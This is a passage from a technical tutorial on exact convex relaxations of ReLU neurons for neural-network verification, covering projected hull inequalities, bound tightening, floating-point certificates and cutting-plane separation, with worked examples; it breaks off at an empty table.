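Could some of the 2ᵈ inequalities follow from the rest? Anderson and colleagues prove that they cannot, provided the neuron is unstable. The feasible set in (x, y, z) has n + 2 dimensions, so an inequality defines a facet if it holds with equality at n + 2 feasible points in general position (meaning that none of them lies in the flat surface through the others). For a given I, the points are these:

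- x = L′ with y = 0 and z = 0
- x = U′ with y = M⁺ and z = 1
- for each input outside I, the all-low point L′ with that input raised slightly, still with y = 0 and z = 0
- for each input in I, the all-high point U′ with that input lowered slightly, with y = f(x) and z = 1

Small moves are safe because M⁻ is strictly negative and M⁺ strictly positive, so the neuron stays off near L′ and on near U′. At z = 0, the right side of the inequality is Σ(i∈I) wᵢ(xᵢ − L′ᵢ), which ignores the inputs outside I. At z = 1, it is f(x) with the inputs outside I fixed at U′ᵢ, which leaves the inputs in I free to move. Each facet therefore joins a face of the off state to a face of the on state, and every input is free to move in exactly one of them. (The remark after the proposition in the conference paper has I and its complement the wrong way round, though the proof is right.)

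For the running example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 on the unit square, the family has four members:

| I | Inequality |
|---|---|
| empty | y ≤ 0.5z |
| {1} | y ≤ x₁ − 0.5z |
| {2} | y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z |
| {1, 2} | y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5z |

Big-M has only the top and bottom rows, so it allows y = 0.25 at x = (1, 0). At that input, the row for {2} becomes y ≤ −0.5z. Since y cannot be negative, z and y must both be 0.

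### Eliminating z as well

A verifier that solves linear programs and never branches has no use for z, so it may as well go too. In the example, the top row says that z ≥ 2y and the other three rows are upper bounds on z. Pairing them gives

y ≤ 0.5x₁

y ≤ 0.5x₂

y ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂)

The last of these is the triangle's upper line, which is redundant because it is the average of the other two. The bounds 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 also yield nothing new. The single-neuron hull in (x, y) thus needs two upper bounds, although the description with z needed four. An inequality that is necessary in (x, y, z) may add no separate constraint in (x, y).

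For a general neuron, some notation shortens the work. Let tᵢ = (xᵢ − L′ᵢ)/(U′ᵢ − L′ᵢ), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far input i has moved towards the end that favours the neuron. Let Wᵢ = wᵢ(U′ᵢ − L′ᵢ), the most that input i can add to the pre-activation. And let

ℓ(I) = Σ(i∈I) wᵢL′ᵢ + Σ(i∉I) wᵢU′ᵢ + b

This is the pre-activation at the corner where the inputs in I are low and all others are high, so ℓ(empty) = M⁺ and ℓ(all) = M⁻. Collecting the terms in z, each member of the family becomes

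y ≤ Σ(i∈I) Wᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I)z

So ℓ(I) is also the coefficient of z. Members with ℓ(I) > 0 bound z from below, and members with ℓ(I) < 0 bound it from above. Pairing every lower bound with every upper bound could produce about 4ᵈ⁻¹ inequalities, far more than is practical.

Nearly all the pairs turn out to be redundant. Fix x and let z grow from 0 to 1. The tightest limit on y is the sum of minima from before, which in the new notation is

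M⁻z + W₁·min(z, t₁) + … + Wₙ·min(z, tₙ)

The limit's slope starts at M⁺ if every tᵢ is positive, drops by Wᵢ as z passes each tᵢ, and reaches M⁻ once z has passed them all. The limit is therefore highest where the slope turns from non-negative to negative, which happens at z = tₕ for some input h. If I is the set of inputs that z passed earlier, the slope is ℓ(I) just before tₕ and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) just after. Substituting z = tₕ gives the highest possible y at that x.

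This is Theorem 1 of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. For an unstable neuron, the single-neuron hull consists of all (x, y) with L ≤ x ≤ U, y ≥ 0, y ≥ f(x) and

y ≤ Σ(i∈I) wᵢ(xᵢ − L′ᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(xₕ − L′ₕ)/(U′ₕ − L′ₕ)

for every pair (I, h) with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0, where I contains only inputs with non-zero weight. In the short notation the right side is Σ(i∈I) Wᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I)tₕ, which is the earlier family with tₕ in place of z. Every such inequality holds on the whole hull, because it is a weighted average of the members for I and I ∪ {h}, with weights that make z cancel.

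In the running example, ℓ(empty) = 0.5 and ℓ({1}) = ℓ({2}) = −0.5. The only pairs are (empty, 1) and (empty, 2), which give y ≤ 0.5x₁ and y ≤ 0.5x₂.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do this elimination with linear-programming duality instead of slopes. The dual is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited capacity with the smallest possible objective value and may take part of an item. The greedy solution takes whole items, which form the set I, until the next item, h, no longer fits, and then takes part of h.

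### The same inequalities from sorting

The paper's other proof starts from the neuron's output as a function of x, without using z, and derives the hull's upper boundary. At a given x, this boundary is the highest average output obtainable from inputs that average to x.

To find the largest average output, we only need to consider corners of the box. The output is a convex function of x, so replacing an input with corners that average to it never lowers the average output. But a box has 2ⁿ corners, and a point inside it can be written as an average of corners in many ways.

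Supermodularity determines which average of corners gives the highest output for a given input. A function on the corners is supermodular if raising one input adds at least as much when more of the other inputs are already high. A neuron has this property after the change to tᵢ, because all the Wᵢ are non-negative and the slope of the ReLU never decreases as its input grows. Suppose an average gives equal weight to two corners, one with only the inputs in S high and one with only the inputs in T high, and neither set contains the other. Replacing them with the corners for S ∪ T and S ∩ T keeps the average input the same and does not lower the average output.

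In the running example, the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and both give output 0. Swapping them for (0, 0) and (1, 1) keeps the same average input but raises the average output to 0.25.

Repeating the swap leaves a chain of corners, each with all the high inputs of the previous one and at least one more. For a given x, the chain starts at the all-low corner and raises the inputs one at a time in descending order of tᵢ. At x = (0.6, 0.3), the chain is (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Only the last corner has a positive output, 0.5, so the boundary is at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is 0.5x₂. The triangle allows 0.225.

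Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, give the general formula, which they credit to earlier work by Tawarmalani and colleagues. If g(j) is the neuron's output after the first j inputs in the sorted order have gone up, and t₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th largest of the tᵢ, the boundary is at

g(0) + Σⱼ (g(j) − g(j − 1))·t₍ⱼ₎

Each input's coefficient is the increase in output that it caused. Inputs raised while the ReLU stays off do not increase the output. The input h that switches the neuron on increases it by ℓ(I), and each later input increases it by the full Wᵢ. These later inputs form the set I, so the formula gives the same inequality as before.

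### Counting the inequalities

We can raise n inputs in n! orders, and each order gives one upper bound on y. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that for a general convex activation function, all n! bounds can be necessary. For a ReLU, many orders give the same inequality, because it depends only on h and the set of inputs that come after h.

Each pair (I, h) also corresponds to an edge of the box along which the neuron switches. The neuron is on at one end of the edge, where the inputs in I are low and the others high, and off at the other end, where h is low as well. The number of inequalities is therefore the number of edges that the surface f(x) = 0 cuts.

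Suppose all d inputs have non-zero weight. Any route from the all-low corner to the all-high corner that switches one input at a time from low to high includes exactly one edge that the surface cuts. Switching the inputs in cyclic order, starting from a different input each time, gives d routes that share no edge, so the surface cuts at least d edges.

For the upper limit, count routes. An edge that raises one more input when k are already high lies on k!·(d − k − 1)! of the d! routes. Each route uses exactly one cut edge, so there are most cut edges when each lies on as few routes as possible, which happens for edges in the middle of the box. This gives

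d ≤ number of pairs ≤ ⌈d/2⌉ · (d choose ⌈d/2⌉)

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up and (d choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of d. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get the upper limit by adapting a 1971 result of Patrick O'Neil on planes that cut a cube.

Where a neuron falls in this range depends on its bias and on how uneven its weights are. With ten equal weights on the unit box, a neuron needs 10 upper bounds if raising one input from 0 to 1 switches it on, 360 if it takes three inputs, and 1,260 if it takes five or six. As in the running example, a neuron with d inputs that is on at only one corner of the box needs d upper bounds.

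The paper's example of the upper limit needs a small correction. It sets all weights to 1 and the bias to −⌈d/2⌉, which makes ℓ(I) equal to 0 for every pair. The term with h then vanishes, so pairs with the same I give the same inequality. For d = 10, only 252 of the 1,260 inequalities are different. Adding ½ to the bias makes ℓ(I) equal to ½, and all 1,260 are then different and necessary.

The table compares the three exact descriptions of one unstable neuron with d inputs, all with non-zero weight.

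| d | With copies and z: variables added | With copies and z: inequalities | With z only: upper bounds on y | With x and y only: upper bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 42 | 1,024 | 10 to 1,260 |
| 20 | 21 | 82 | 1,048,576 | 20 to 1,847,560 |
| 100 | 101 | 402 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 to about 5 × 10³⁰ |

The two projected forms also need y ≥ 0, y ≥ f(x) and the 2d bounds of the box, but these don't affect the comparison when d is large.

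### What one auxiliary variable buys

All three descriptions allow exactly the same pairs (x, y), so a linear program gives the same bound on the network's output whichever one it uses for every neuron. The choice does affect how long the bound takes to compute.

Keeping z does not avoid the exponential size. In the worst case for the description without z, adding it reduces the size by a factor of 1.2 at d = 10 and about 4 at d = 100. It can also make the description much larger. A neuron that is on at only one corner of a box with 100 inputs needs 100 upper bounds without z and 2¹⁰⁰ with it. Copies of the inputs shorten the description, but z can lengthen it because z is only the total weight on the on state, and the formulation must then be exact in z as well as in x and y. Treating the inputs in groups is a middle way between one auxiliary variable and a copy of every input.

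An exact solver still needs z for branching, and the hull in (x, y) is not a full substitute for that purpose. Suppose we add y ≤ 0.5x₁ and y ≤ 0.5x₂ to the big-M formulation of the running example. The projection onto (x, y) is now exact, so the formulation is sharp. But it still has a corner at x = (1, 0), y = 0, z = 2/3, where z is fractional although the input determines that the neuron is off. The family with z excludes this point, since y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z forces z to 0 there. Anderson and colleagues note that, in general, combining big-M with an exact relaxation in (x, y) can be weaker than a formulation designed with the on-off variables in mind.

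The description without z is more convenient for verifiers that do not branch. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that the version with z is no tighter and adds a variable for every neuron. They also see no clear way to use it in fast propagation methods, which replace each neuron's output with a linear function of its inputs. An inequality from Theorem 1 already gives such a function.

### Other activation functions

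The elimination uses few properties specific to the ReLU. The leaky ReLU, max(αv, v) with α between 0 and 1, is also the larger of two linear functions of the pre-activation v, and Anderson and colleagues give an ideal formulation for it with one inequality for each subset of the inputs.

Max pooling, common in image classifiers, outputs the largest of several values, typically four or nine. Anderson and colleagues treat it as the maximum of k linear functions of the same n inputs. The two-way choice for each input becomes a k-way choice, giving up to kⁿ inequalities. Their formulation is sharp and remains sharp when a solver fixes some of the on-off variables, but their proof that it is ideal covers only k = 2.

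The projection also works for some networks without ReLUs. In a binarized network, all weights are −1, 0 or 1. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) obtains the hull of a neuron in such a network by applying Balas's construction to the neuron's two states and then eliminating the copies of the inputs.

The exact hull is harder to write for the clipped ReLU, max(0, min(C, v)), which stops rising at a ceiling C. Its slope falls back to 0 there, so the function is no longer supermodular on the corners and the sorting argument is not enough. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) considers the clipped ReLU because the ordinary ReLU has no ceiling, which is one reason big-M constants grow quickly with depth. The paper uses a big-M formulation with two binary variables. Both are 0 when the neuron is off, both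 are 1 when it is at the ceiling, and only one is 1 in between.

Carrasco and Muñoz cover this case too, with a result that applies to any continuous activation function that is convex up to some point and concave after it. Such functions include the clipped ReLU and smooth curves such as the sigmoid. They compute the hull's upper boundary by recursion. Depending on where x lies, the boundary is given by the function itself, a linear piece, or a rescaled copy of the same problem with one input fixed at its high end. The recursion leaves at most n one-dimensional problems to solve. For the lower boundary, they apply the same method to the function turned upside down. With a curved activation, the hull is no longer a polyhedron, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it, but the recursion still produces a separating inequality for any point outside the hull.

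## Computing the bounds that both forms depend on

Both descriptions of the single-neuron hull take the input box L ≤ x ≤ U as given, and they are exact only for that box. In the running example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 on the unit square, the hull allows only y = 0 at (1, 0). If the verifier has only the looser bounds 0 and 2 for each input, (1, 0) is halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 0), where the outputs are 0 and 0.5, so the hull over the larger box must also allow y = 0.25. The triangle wrongly allows this same value at (1, 0) even with the unit-square bounds.

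The verification problem specifies the input box for the first hidden layer. Every later layer takes the outputs of other neurons as inputs, so the verifier has to compute the ranges of those outputs. If a pre-activation lies between M⁻ and M⁺, the neuron's output lies between max(0, M⁻) and max(0, M⁺), and these become L and U for the next layer. A loose range in one layer therefore enlarges the boxes in the next, which loosens the hulls there and the ranges in all later layers.

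### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest method. It computes M⁻ and M⁺ from each neuron's input box, as for the big-M constants, and passes the resulting output ranges on to the next layer. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, give a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it has two hidden layers of two neurons:

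h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1)

g₁ = max(0, −h₁ + 2h₂ − 2)

g₂ = max(0, −2h₁ + h₂)

output = 2g₁ − g₂

The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −2 to 2, so the first two pre-activations range from −3 to 1 and from −1 to 3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 3. Then the pre-activation of g₂ is at least −2·1 + 0 = −2 and at most −2·0 + 3 = 3.

Its true range is 0 to 2. It would reach 3 only if h₂ were 3 and h₁ were 0, but h₂ = 3 requires x₁ − x₂ = 2, which makes h₁ = 1. The pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce form a bent line from (0, 0) to (0, 2) to (1, 3), and interval arithmetic replaces this line with the rectangle around it. The same happens in any network whose neurons share inputs. Beyond the first layer, the true input region is therefore usually not a box, and even an exact hull over the box covers combinations of inputs that never occur.

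### Two linear programs per neuron

Optimisation-based bound tightening recovers some of these lost correlations by letting a solver look for the extreme values of each pre-activation:

1. Bound the first hidden layer by interval arithmetic. Over a box of network inputs this is already exact.
2. Relax the neurons of that layer, using the bounds just found.
3. For each neuron in the next layer, minimise and then maximise its pre-activation over all the constraints written so far.
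4. Use the results to relax this layer, and repeat from step 3.

In the example, using triangles for the first layer in step 3 tightens the bounds on the pre-activation of g₂ from [−2, 3] to [−0.5, 2.25]. The constraints now tie h₁ and h₂ to the same x₁ − x₂, though only loosely.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) gives the number of linear programs as twice the number of neurons. Skipping the first layer greatly reduces this number in some networks. For the convolutional digit classifier with 3,604 hidden neurons, it reduces the number from 7,208 to 1,800. The programs within a layer are independent, so they can run in parallel, but they get larger with depth because each contains the relaxations of all earlier layers. The bounds must be recomputed for every new image, although the same bounds can be used for all the wrong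 classes of one image.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared two ways to compute the bounds. On a digit classifier with eight layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly, a fast propagation method, took 5.6 seconds per image and verified 259 images. Solving triangle linear programs at every neuron took 47 minutes per image and verified 307. On the convolutional classifier, switching from DeepPoly to the linear programs raised the time per image from 0.9 to 23 seconds and the number of images verified from 162 to 242. Interval arithmetic alone is enough for many neurons in convolutional networks, so their implementation tries it first and runs the solver only on the rest.

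The relaxation in step 3 can be the triangle, the single-neuron hull or something looser. De Palma and colleagues suggest using less computation for the intermediate bounds, since every neuron needs two linear programs and the final bound needs only one. In their experiments, they computed the intermediate bounds without linear programs, taking the tighter bound from two propagation methods at each neuron.

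At the other extreme, a verifier can keep the on-off variables and solve a mixed-integer program for each bound. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared this with the linear version on 96 digit classifiers, allowing up to an hour per bound. The two sets of bounds were mostly close, but the relative gap between them grew exponentially from layer to layer. At worst, in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the linear program's bound was twice the exact one.

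Badilla and colleagues then gave the bounds to an exact solver, with ten verification problems per architecture and an hour for each. The solver solved the most problems to optimality with bounds from mixed-integer programs. When a gap of 1% counted as solved, bounds from linear programs did better overall, but mixed-integer bounds still did better on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues recommend linear programs as a rule of thumb, and suggest a hybrid that uses bounds that are quick to compute in the first layers and mixed-integer bounds in the last.

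The hour given to the solver did not include the time spent computing the bounds, which favours the slower method. The faster method's bounds were also much cruder than those from interval arithmetic as described above, because it assigns one number to a whole layer: the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron, times the largest upper bound in the previous layer, plus the largest bias. In the example network, this gives −11 to 11 for both neurons of the second layer. These bounds still worked well on shallow networks, which suggests that interval arithmetic would too.

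### Neurons that drop out

Tighter bounds also reduce the number of unstable neurons. A stable neuron needs neither form of the hull, because a single linear equation replaces both.

Interval arithmetic and the linear programs both leave the neuron g₂ unstable, but its exact range is 0 to 2, so it is always on. With this range, the verifier can replace g₂ with −2h₁ + h₂, and the linear program for the network's smallest output then returns −1, the true minimum.

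Stable neurons need separate treatment for correctness as well. The formula for the triangle's upper line assumes M⁻ < 0 < M⁺. In an example from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, a neuron's pre-activation lies between 1 and 2.5, so the formula gives y ≤ 2.5(f(x) − 1)/1.5. At f(x) = 1, this requires y ≤ 0, but the neuron's output is 1. The constraint therefore excludes a true point, and a verifier that uses it can certify a false property.

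### When the hull is looser than the triangle

The projected formulation of Anderson and colleagues uses only the bounds on the neuron's inputs, so its two big-M constraints contain the values M⁻ and M⁺ that interval arithmetic computes from the input box. A verifier can compute tighter pre-activation bounds, m⁻ and m⁺, by solving linear programs, and the triangle relaxation uses them. If the hull formulation does not use them too, it can be weaker than the triangle relaxation.

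De Palma and colleagues built their network to show this. The table gives lower bounds on its output. The treatment of g₂ varies by row, but the relaxation of the first layer is the same in all of them. The second and third values are theirs, and the others come from solving the same linear program with each row's constraints.

| Treatment of g₂ | Pre-activation bounds | Lower bound on the output |
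|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −2 to 3 (intervals) | −1.8 |
| Single-neuron hull | −2 to 3 (intervals) | −1.2857 |
| Triangle | −0.5 to 2.25 (linear programs) | −1.2273 |
| Hull with the tighter bounds added | −0.5 to 2.25 (linear programs) | −1.0658 |
| Always on, so linear | 0 to 2 (exact) | −1 |

The triangle in the third row is enough to prove that the output never falls below −1.25, but the hull in the second row is not, so the triangle excludes some points that the hull allows. The hull also excludes points that the triangle allows. At h₁ = h₂ = 0, the hull allows only g₂ = 0, while the triangle allows values up to 0.41. Using both sets of constraints therefore excludes more points than using either alone.

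The repair is to state the tighter bounds separately for each state of the neuron. In the multiple-choice formulation this takes two more inequalities:

w·x¹ + bz ≤ m⁺z

w·x⁰ + b(1 − z) ≥ m⁻(1 − z)

The left side of the first is y, and the left side of the second is f(x) − y. They are therefore the same as

y ≤ m⁺z

y ≤ f(x) − m⁻(1 − z)

These two inequalities are the big-M bounds with tighter constants. They contain no copies of the inputs, so eliminating the copies leaves them unchanged. The repaired projected formulation adds them to the old family, and it is exact for the part of the box where f(x) lies between m⁻ and m⁺.

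A verifier that keeps only x and y can add the triangle's upper line, computed from m⁻ and m⁺, to its inequalities. This is sound and makes the relaxation at least as tight as the triangle, but the result is no longer exact. Suppose the running example also has the bound f(x) ≤ 0.25. At x = (0.3, 0.9), the hull over the square allows y up to 0.15 and the new triangle allows 0.17, but the repaired formulation with z allows only 0.1. The missing inequalities come from pairing the two new constraints with the rest of the family when eliminating z.

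Even the repaired hull uses only bounds on each input and a range for one weighted sum. Adding bounds on sums over groups of inputs can recover more of the true region, but no description of a single neuron can capture correlations between neurons.

### Constants that grow with depth

The width of a pre-activation's interval is the sum of |wᵢ|(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) over its inputs. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 5, the widths can grow fivefold with every layer. Christoph Plate and colleagues measured this growth and tested several remedies in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. They trained 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers to approximate three standard test functions of two variables, and gave the solver Gurobi 300 seconds to minimise each network's output.

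With interval arithmetic, the big-M constants typically grew exponentially with depth. In one network with ten hidden layers, using linear programs made the last layer's constants about a hundred times smaller, but the constants still grew exponentially. The table compares networks that use each remedy with otherwise similar networks that don't. Widths and times are geometric means of ratios, and the times cover only problems that the solver finished both with and without the remedy.

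| Remedy | Interval width | Stable neurons (percentage points) | Solving time | Solved with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program bounds | 0.54 | +5.5 | 0.57 | 912 / 911 of 1,080 |
| Rescaled weights | 0.39 | 0 | 0.94 | 307 / 303 of 360 |
| Rescaled weights and linear-program bounds | 0.16 | +7.2 | 0.47 | 299 / 303 of 360 |
| ReLU clipped at 2 | 0.42 | +2.9 | 0.93 | 609 / 608 of 720 |
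| Weight penalty of 10⁻⁵ in training | 0.05 | +12.2 | 0.11 | 352 / 151 of 360 |
| Weight penalty of 10⁻³ in training | 0.01 | +37.9 | 0.03 | 349 / 151 of 360 |

Rescaling uses the fact that max(0, cv) = c·max(0, v) for any c > 0. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore does not change the function the network computes. Plate and colleagues choose the factors that minimize the sum of absolute weights and biases, which is a convex problem in the logarithms of the factors.

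Rescaling shrinks the intervals by more than half but hardly speeds up the solver, because the neuron's bounds, triangle and output all scale by the same c. The relaxation is therefore as loose as before relative to the values it contains, and rescaling cannot make a neuron stable. The gain is larger in the third row than in the first, probably because the first row includes clipped ReLUs and the third does not. Large constants are a sign of loose bounds, and shrinking them helps mainly when the bounds get tighter relative to the neuron's true range.

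The penalty on absolute weights during training worked far better than anything done afterwards, and more than doubled the number of networks the solver could handle. Strong penalties made the networks less accurate, especially on the function with the most local oscillations, while moderate ones sometimes improved accuracy. Training with 10% dropout, which switches neurons off at random, instead made intervals about 13 times wider and increased solving time almost sixfold. These networks had only two inputs, so the ratios are at best a rough guide to image classifiers.

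### Rounding

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers use floating-point numbers. Gurobi's default tolerances are 10⁻⁶, so it can accept a solution that slightly violates the constraints. A result is therefore not a proof if it clears the threshold by less than the possible error.

Very small weights make this worse. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that such weights in their convolutional networks led to imprecise solutions and sometimes to linear programs with no solution. For their linear-programming methods, they therefore set every weight and computed bound with magnitude below 10⁻⁵ to zero, and they acknowledge that this makes the problem approximate. With 800 inputs between 0 and 1, removing the weights changes one neuron's pre-activation by less than 0.008, though later layers can magnify that error. Changing the bounds is riskier, because a lower bound of −0.000005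 becomes 0 and an unstable neuron is then treated as always on. Rounding a bound is safe only if it widens the interval. Badilla and colleagues also removed small weights for stability, with thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, and their results are about the pruned networks.

A related mistake is to use the best solution found as a bound on a pre-activation when a mixed-integer solver runs out of time. Only the solver's proven limit on how good any solution could be is a valid bound, and Badilla and colleagues use that limit.

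The remedy for a solver that cannot be trusted to the last digit is to check its answer separately. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that verifiers export a certificate for each bound, made of rational numbers. A certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers, one per constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its number and adding them up must give exactly the claimed bound, or a stronger one. The upper bound of 2.25 on the pre-activation of g₂ has a certificate with three multipliers:

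1 × [ h₂ ≤ ¾(x₁ − x₂) + 3/2 ]

¾ × [ x₁ − x₂ − 1 ≤ h₁ ]

5/4 × [ 0 ≤ h₁ ]

The terms in x₁ − x₂ cancel in the sum, which leaves −2h₁ + h₂ ≤ 9/4. Checking this takes a few exact multiplications and no solver. By linear-programming duality, such multipliers exist for every bound that a linear program with rational data can prove. If rounding makes the solver's multipliers slightly wrong, adding small multiples of the constraints L ≤ x ≤ U can correct the error, but the resulting bound is slightly weaker.

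The same idea covers cases that branch and bound discards, where the multipliers have to produce a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1/12. Gokavarapu proves that this never takes more than d + 1 constraints, where d is the number of variables. The worked examples have only one or two neurons, so they show that the method is correct but not how much computation it needs on a large network.

A certificate assumes that the constraints it starts from are valid. The first line above is the triangle's upper line for h₂, which is valid only because the pre-activation of h₂ lies between −1 and 3. A complete proof therefore needs certificates for every layer in order, and for the network's original weights. This proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's computations are also rounded. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses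 this second source of error and cites an earlier paper on fooling a complete verifier.

### Checks for each fault

Most of these faults produce no error message, but each is fairly easy to test for. A single failure of the sampling test in the first row proves that the bounds are invalid, though passing the test does not guarantee that they are valid.

| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign, swapped interval ends, or a triangle on a stable neuron | Run random inputs and adversarial examples through the network. Every pre-activation must lie within its bounds, and every pair (x, y) must satisfy every inequality. |
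| Error in the bound-tightening programs | Run them on the first hidden layer too. Over an input box, they must reproduce the interval bounds. |
| Boxes too large | Print interval widths and the share of unstable neurons by layer. Where widths jump, solve linear programs for a few neurons and see how far the intervals shrink. |
| Inequalities missing from the hull | Maximise y at a few corners of the input box, leaving out any tighter pre-activation bounds. The result must equal the neuron's true output. |
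| Tighter pre-activation bounds left out | Compute the final bound with the triangle and with the hull. The hull's must be at least as tight. |
| Numerical breakdown | Treat "infeasible" as an error when it occurs before any branching, since every real input satisfies the relaxation. |
| Margin smaller than the solver's error | Recompute the bound from the multipliers in rational arithmetic. |
| Weights changed before solving | Check the certificate against the original weights, or add a bound on the change to the result. |

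## Adding only the inequalities that are needed

An exponentially long list of inequalities can be usable because very few of them determine the maximum of a linear program. If the program has N variables, some N of the constraints determine the maximum, and deleting the rest would not change it. The network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 984 variables in the form without z, so at most 984 constraints determine a bound on its output, even though a single neuron in its second layer can have about 5 × 10³⁰ constraints.

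The solver doesn't know in advance which constraints these are. A cutting-plane method finds them as it goes:

1. Solve the linear program with a short list of constraints, such as the triangle at every unstable neuron or a tighter formulation that groups the inputs.
2. For each neuron, look for an inequality of the hull that the solution violates.
3. Add these inequalities (the cuts) and solve again.
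4. Stop when the solution violates none, or when time runs out.

The feasible set of every program in this loop contains all the true input-output pairs, so the bound is valid after any round, and it never gets worse from one round to the next. If the loop ends because no violated inequality remains, the solution lies in the hull of every neuron, and the bound equals the one from the full list of inequalities.

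The running example, with network output y − 0.5x₂, needs only one of the hull's two upper bounds. The triangle relaxation's solution at x = (1, 0) violates y ≤ 0.5x₂, and adding that inequality as a cut lowers the maximum from 0.25 to the exact value, 0.

The loop is only practical if step 2 is fast, which takes a rule that goes straight to the most violated inequality.

### The rule with z

In the form with z, the tightest upper bound on y at a given point uses the smaller of two terms for each input, wᵢ(xᵢ − L′ᵢ(1 − z)) or wᵢU′ᵢz. Anderson and colleagues therefore put input i in I exactly when the first term is smaller.

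The condition is simpler in terms of tᵢ, the position of input i between L′ᵢ and U′ᵢ. Subtracting wᵢL′ᵢz from both terms leaves Wᵢtᵢ and Wᵢz, so the verifier puts input i in I when tᵢ < z. It then computes the right side of the inequality for this I. If y is no larger than this value, the point satisfies all 2ᵈ inequalities.

This takes one comparison and one addition per input. For a whole network, the work is proportional to the number of connections, about as much as running the network once.

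The same idea also gives a linear-time rule for the leaky ReLU. It extends to the maximum of k linear functions, where the rule uses the smallest of k terms for each input instead of the smaller of two. Anderson and colleagues show that this takes time proportional to n·k if the weights have been sorted beforehand.

### The rule without z

In the form without z, the choices are no longer independent, because each inequality needs a set I and an input h with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0. The derivation of the hull found the right pair for a given x by letting z pass the inputs in ascending order of tᵢ. The verifier can do the same by sorting:

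1. Compute tᵢ for every input with non-zero weight, and sort the inputs from the smallest tᵢ to the largest.
2. Start with I empty and ℓ = M⁺.
3. Take the next input. If ℓ − Wᵢ is still at least 0, subtract Wᵢ from ℓ and put the input in I. If not, call this input h and stop.
4. Compare y with Σ(i∈I) Wᵢtᵢ + ℓ·tₕ.

If y is larger, the pair (I, h) gives the most violated inequality. Otherwise, the point satisfies all the upper bounds, leaving only y ≥ 0, y ≥ f(x) and the bounds of the box to check. The procedure assumes an unstable neuron, because step 3 may never find an h for a stable one.

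Sorting takes time proportional to n log n. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that linear time is enough, because finding h is a weighted median problem. The input h is the one at which the running total of the Wᵢ first exceeds M⁺. The linear-time algorithm splits the inputs at the median tᵢ and adds up the Wᵢ in the lower half. If the total exceeds M⁺, h is in the lower half, and the search continues there. Otherwise, the algorithm puts the whole lower half in I, subtracts its total from M⁺, and continues in the upper half. Each step handles half as many inputs as the one before, so the total work is proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + …, which is less than 2n. Their code uses the sorting version.

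### A neuron with three inputs

A neuron with w = (2, 1, 1) and b = −1.5 has pre-activation 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.3 at the input x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), so its true output is 0.3. Over the unit box, the pre-activation ranges from M⁻ = −1.5 to M⁺ = 2.5, so the triangle relaxation allows y to be as large as 2.5 × (0.3 + 1.5)/4 = 1.125 at this input.

Since the box is the unit box and all weights are positive, tᵢ = xᵢ and Wᵢ = wᵢ. In ascending order, the inputs are x₁ = 0.2, x₃ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.9. Start with ℓ = 2.5. Subtracting 2 for the first input leaves 0.5, so input 1 goes into I. Subtracting 1 for the third input would give −0.5, so h = 3. The inequality is

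y ≤ 2x₁ + 0.5x₃

which gives 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 at this input. This neuron is small enough to list all five upper bounds and check the result:

| I | h | Upper bound on y | Value at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 2x₁ + 0.5x₃ | 0.65 |
| {3} | 1 | 1.5x₁ + x₃ | 0.80 |
| {1} | 2 | 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.85 |
| {2} | 1 | 1.5x₁ + x₂ | 1.20 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 0.5x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 1.50 |

The last two are looser at this input than the triangle's bound of 1.125. A single inequality from the hull can therefore be looser than the triangle's upper line at some inputs, so a method that keeps only one upper bound per neuron has to choose one that is tight at the relevant point.

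No convex relaxation of this neuron can close the remaining gap between 0.65 and the true output of 0.3. The input is a weighted average of the corners (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), with weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The neuron's outputs at these corners are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.5, and their average with the same weights is 0.65.

With z in the program, reaching 0.65 takes two cuts. Hold x fixed and let the solver maximise y, starting from big-M:

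| Cuts so far | Best z | Largest y | Inputs with tᵢ < z | Cut to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
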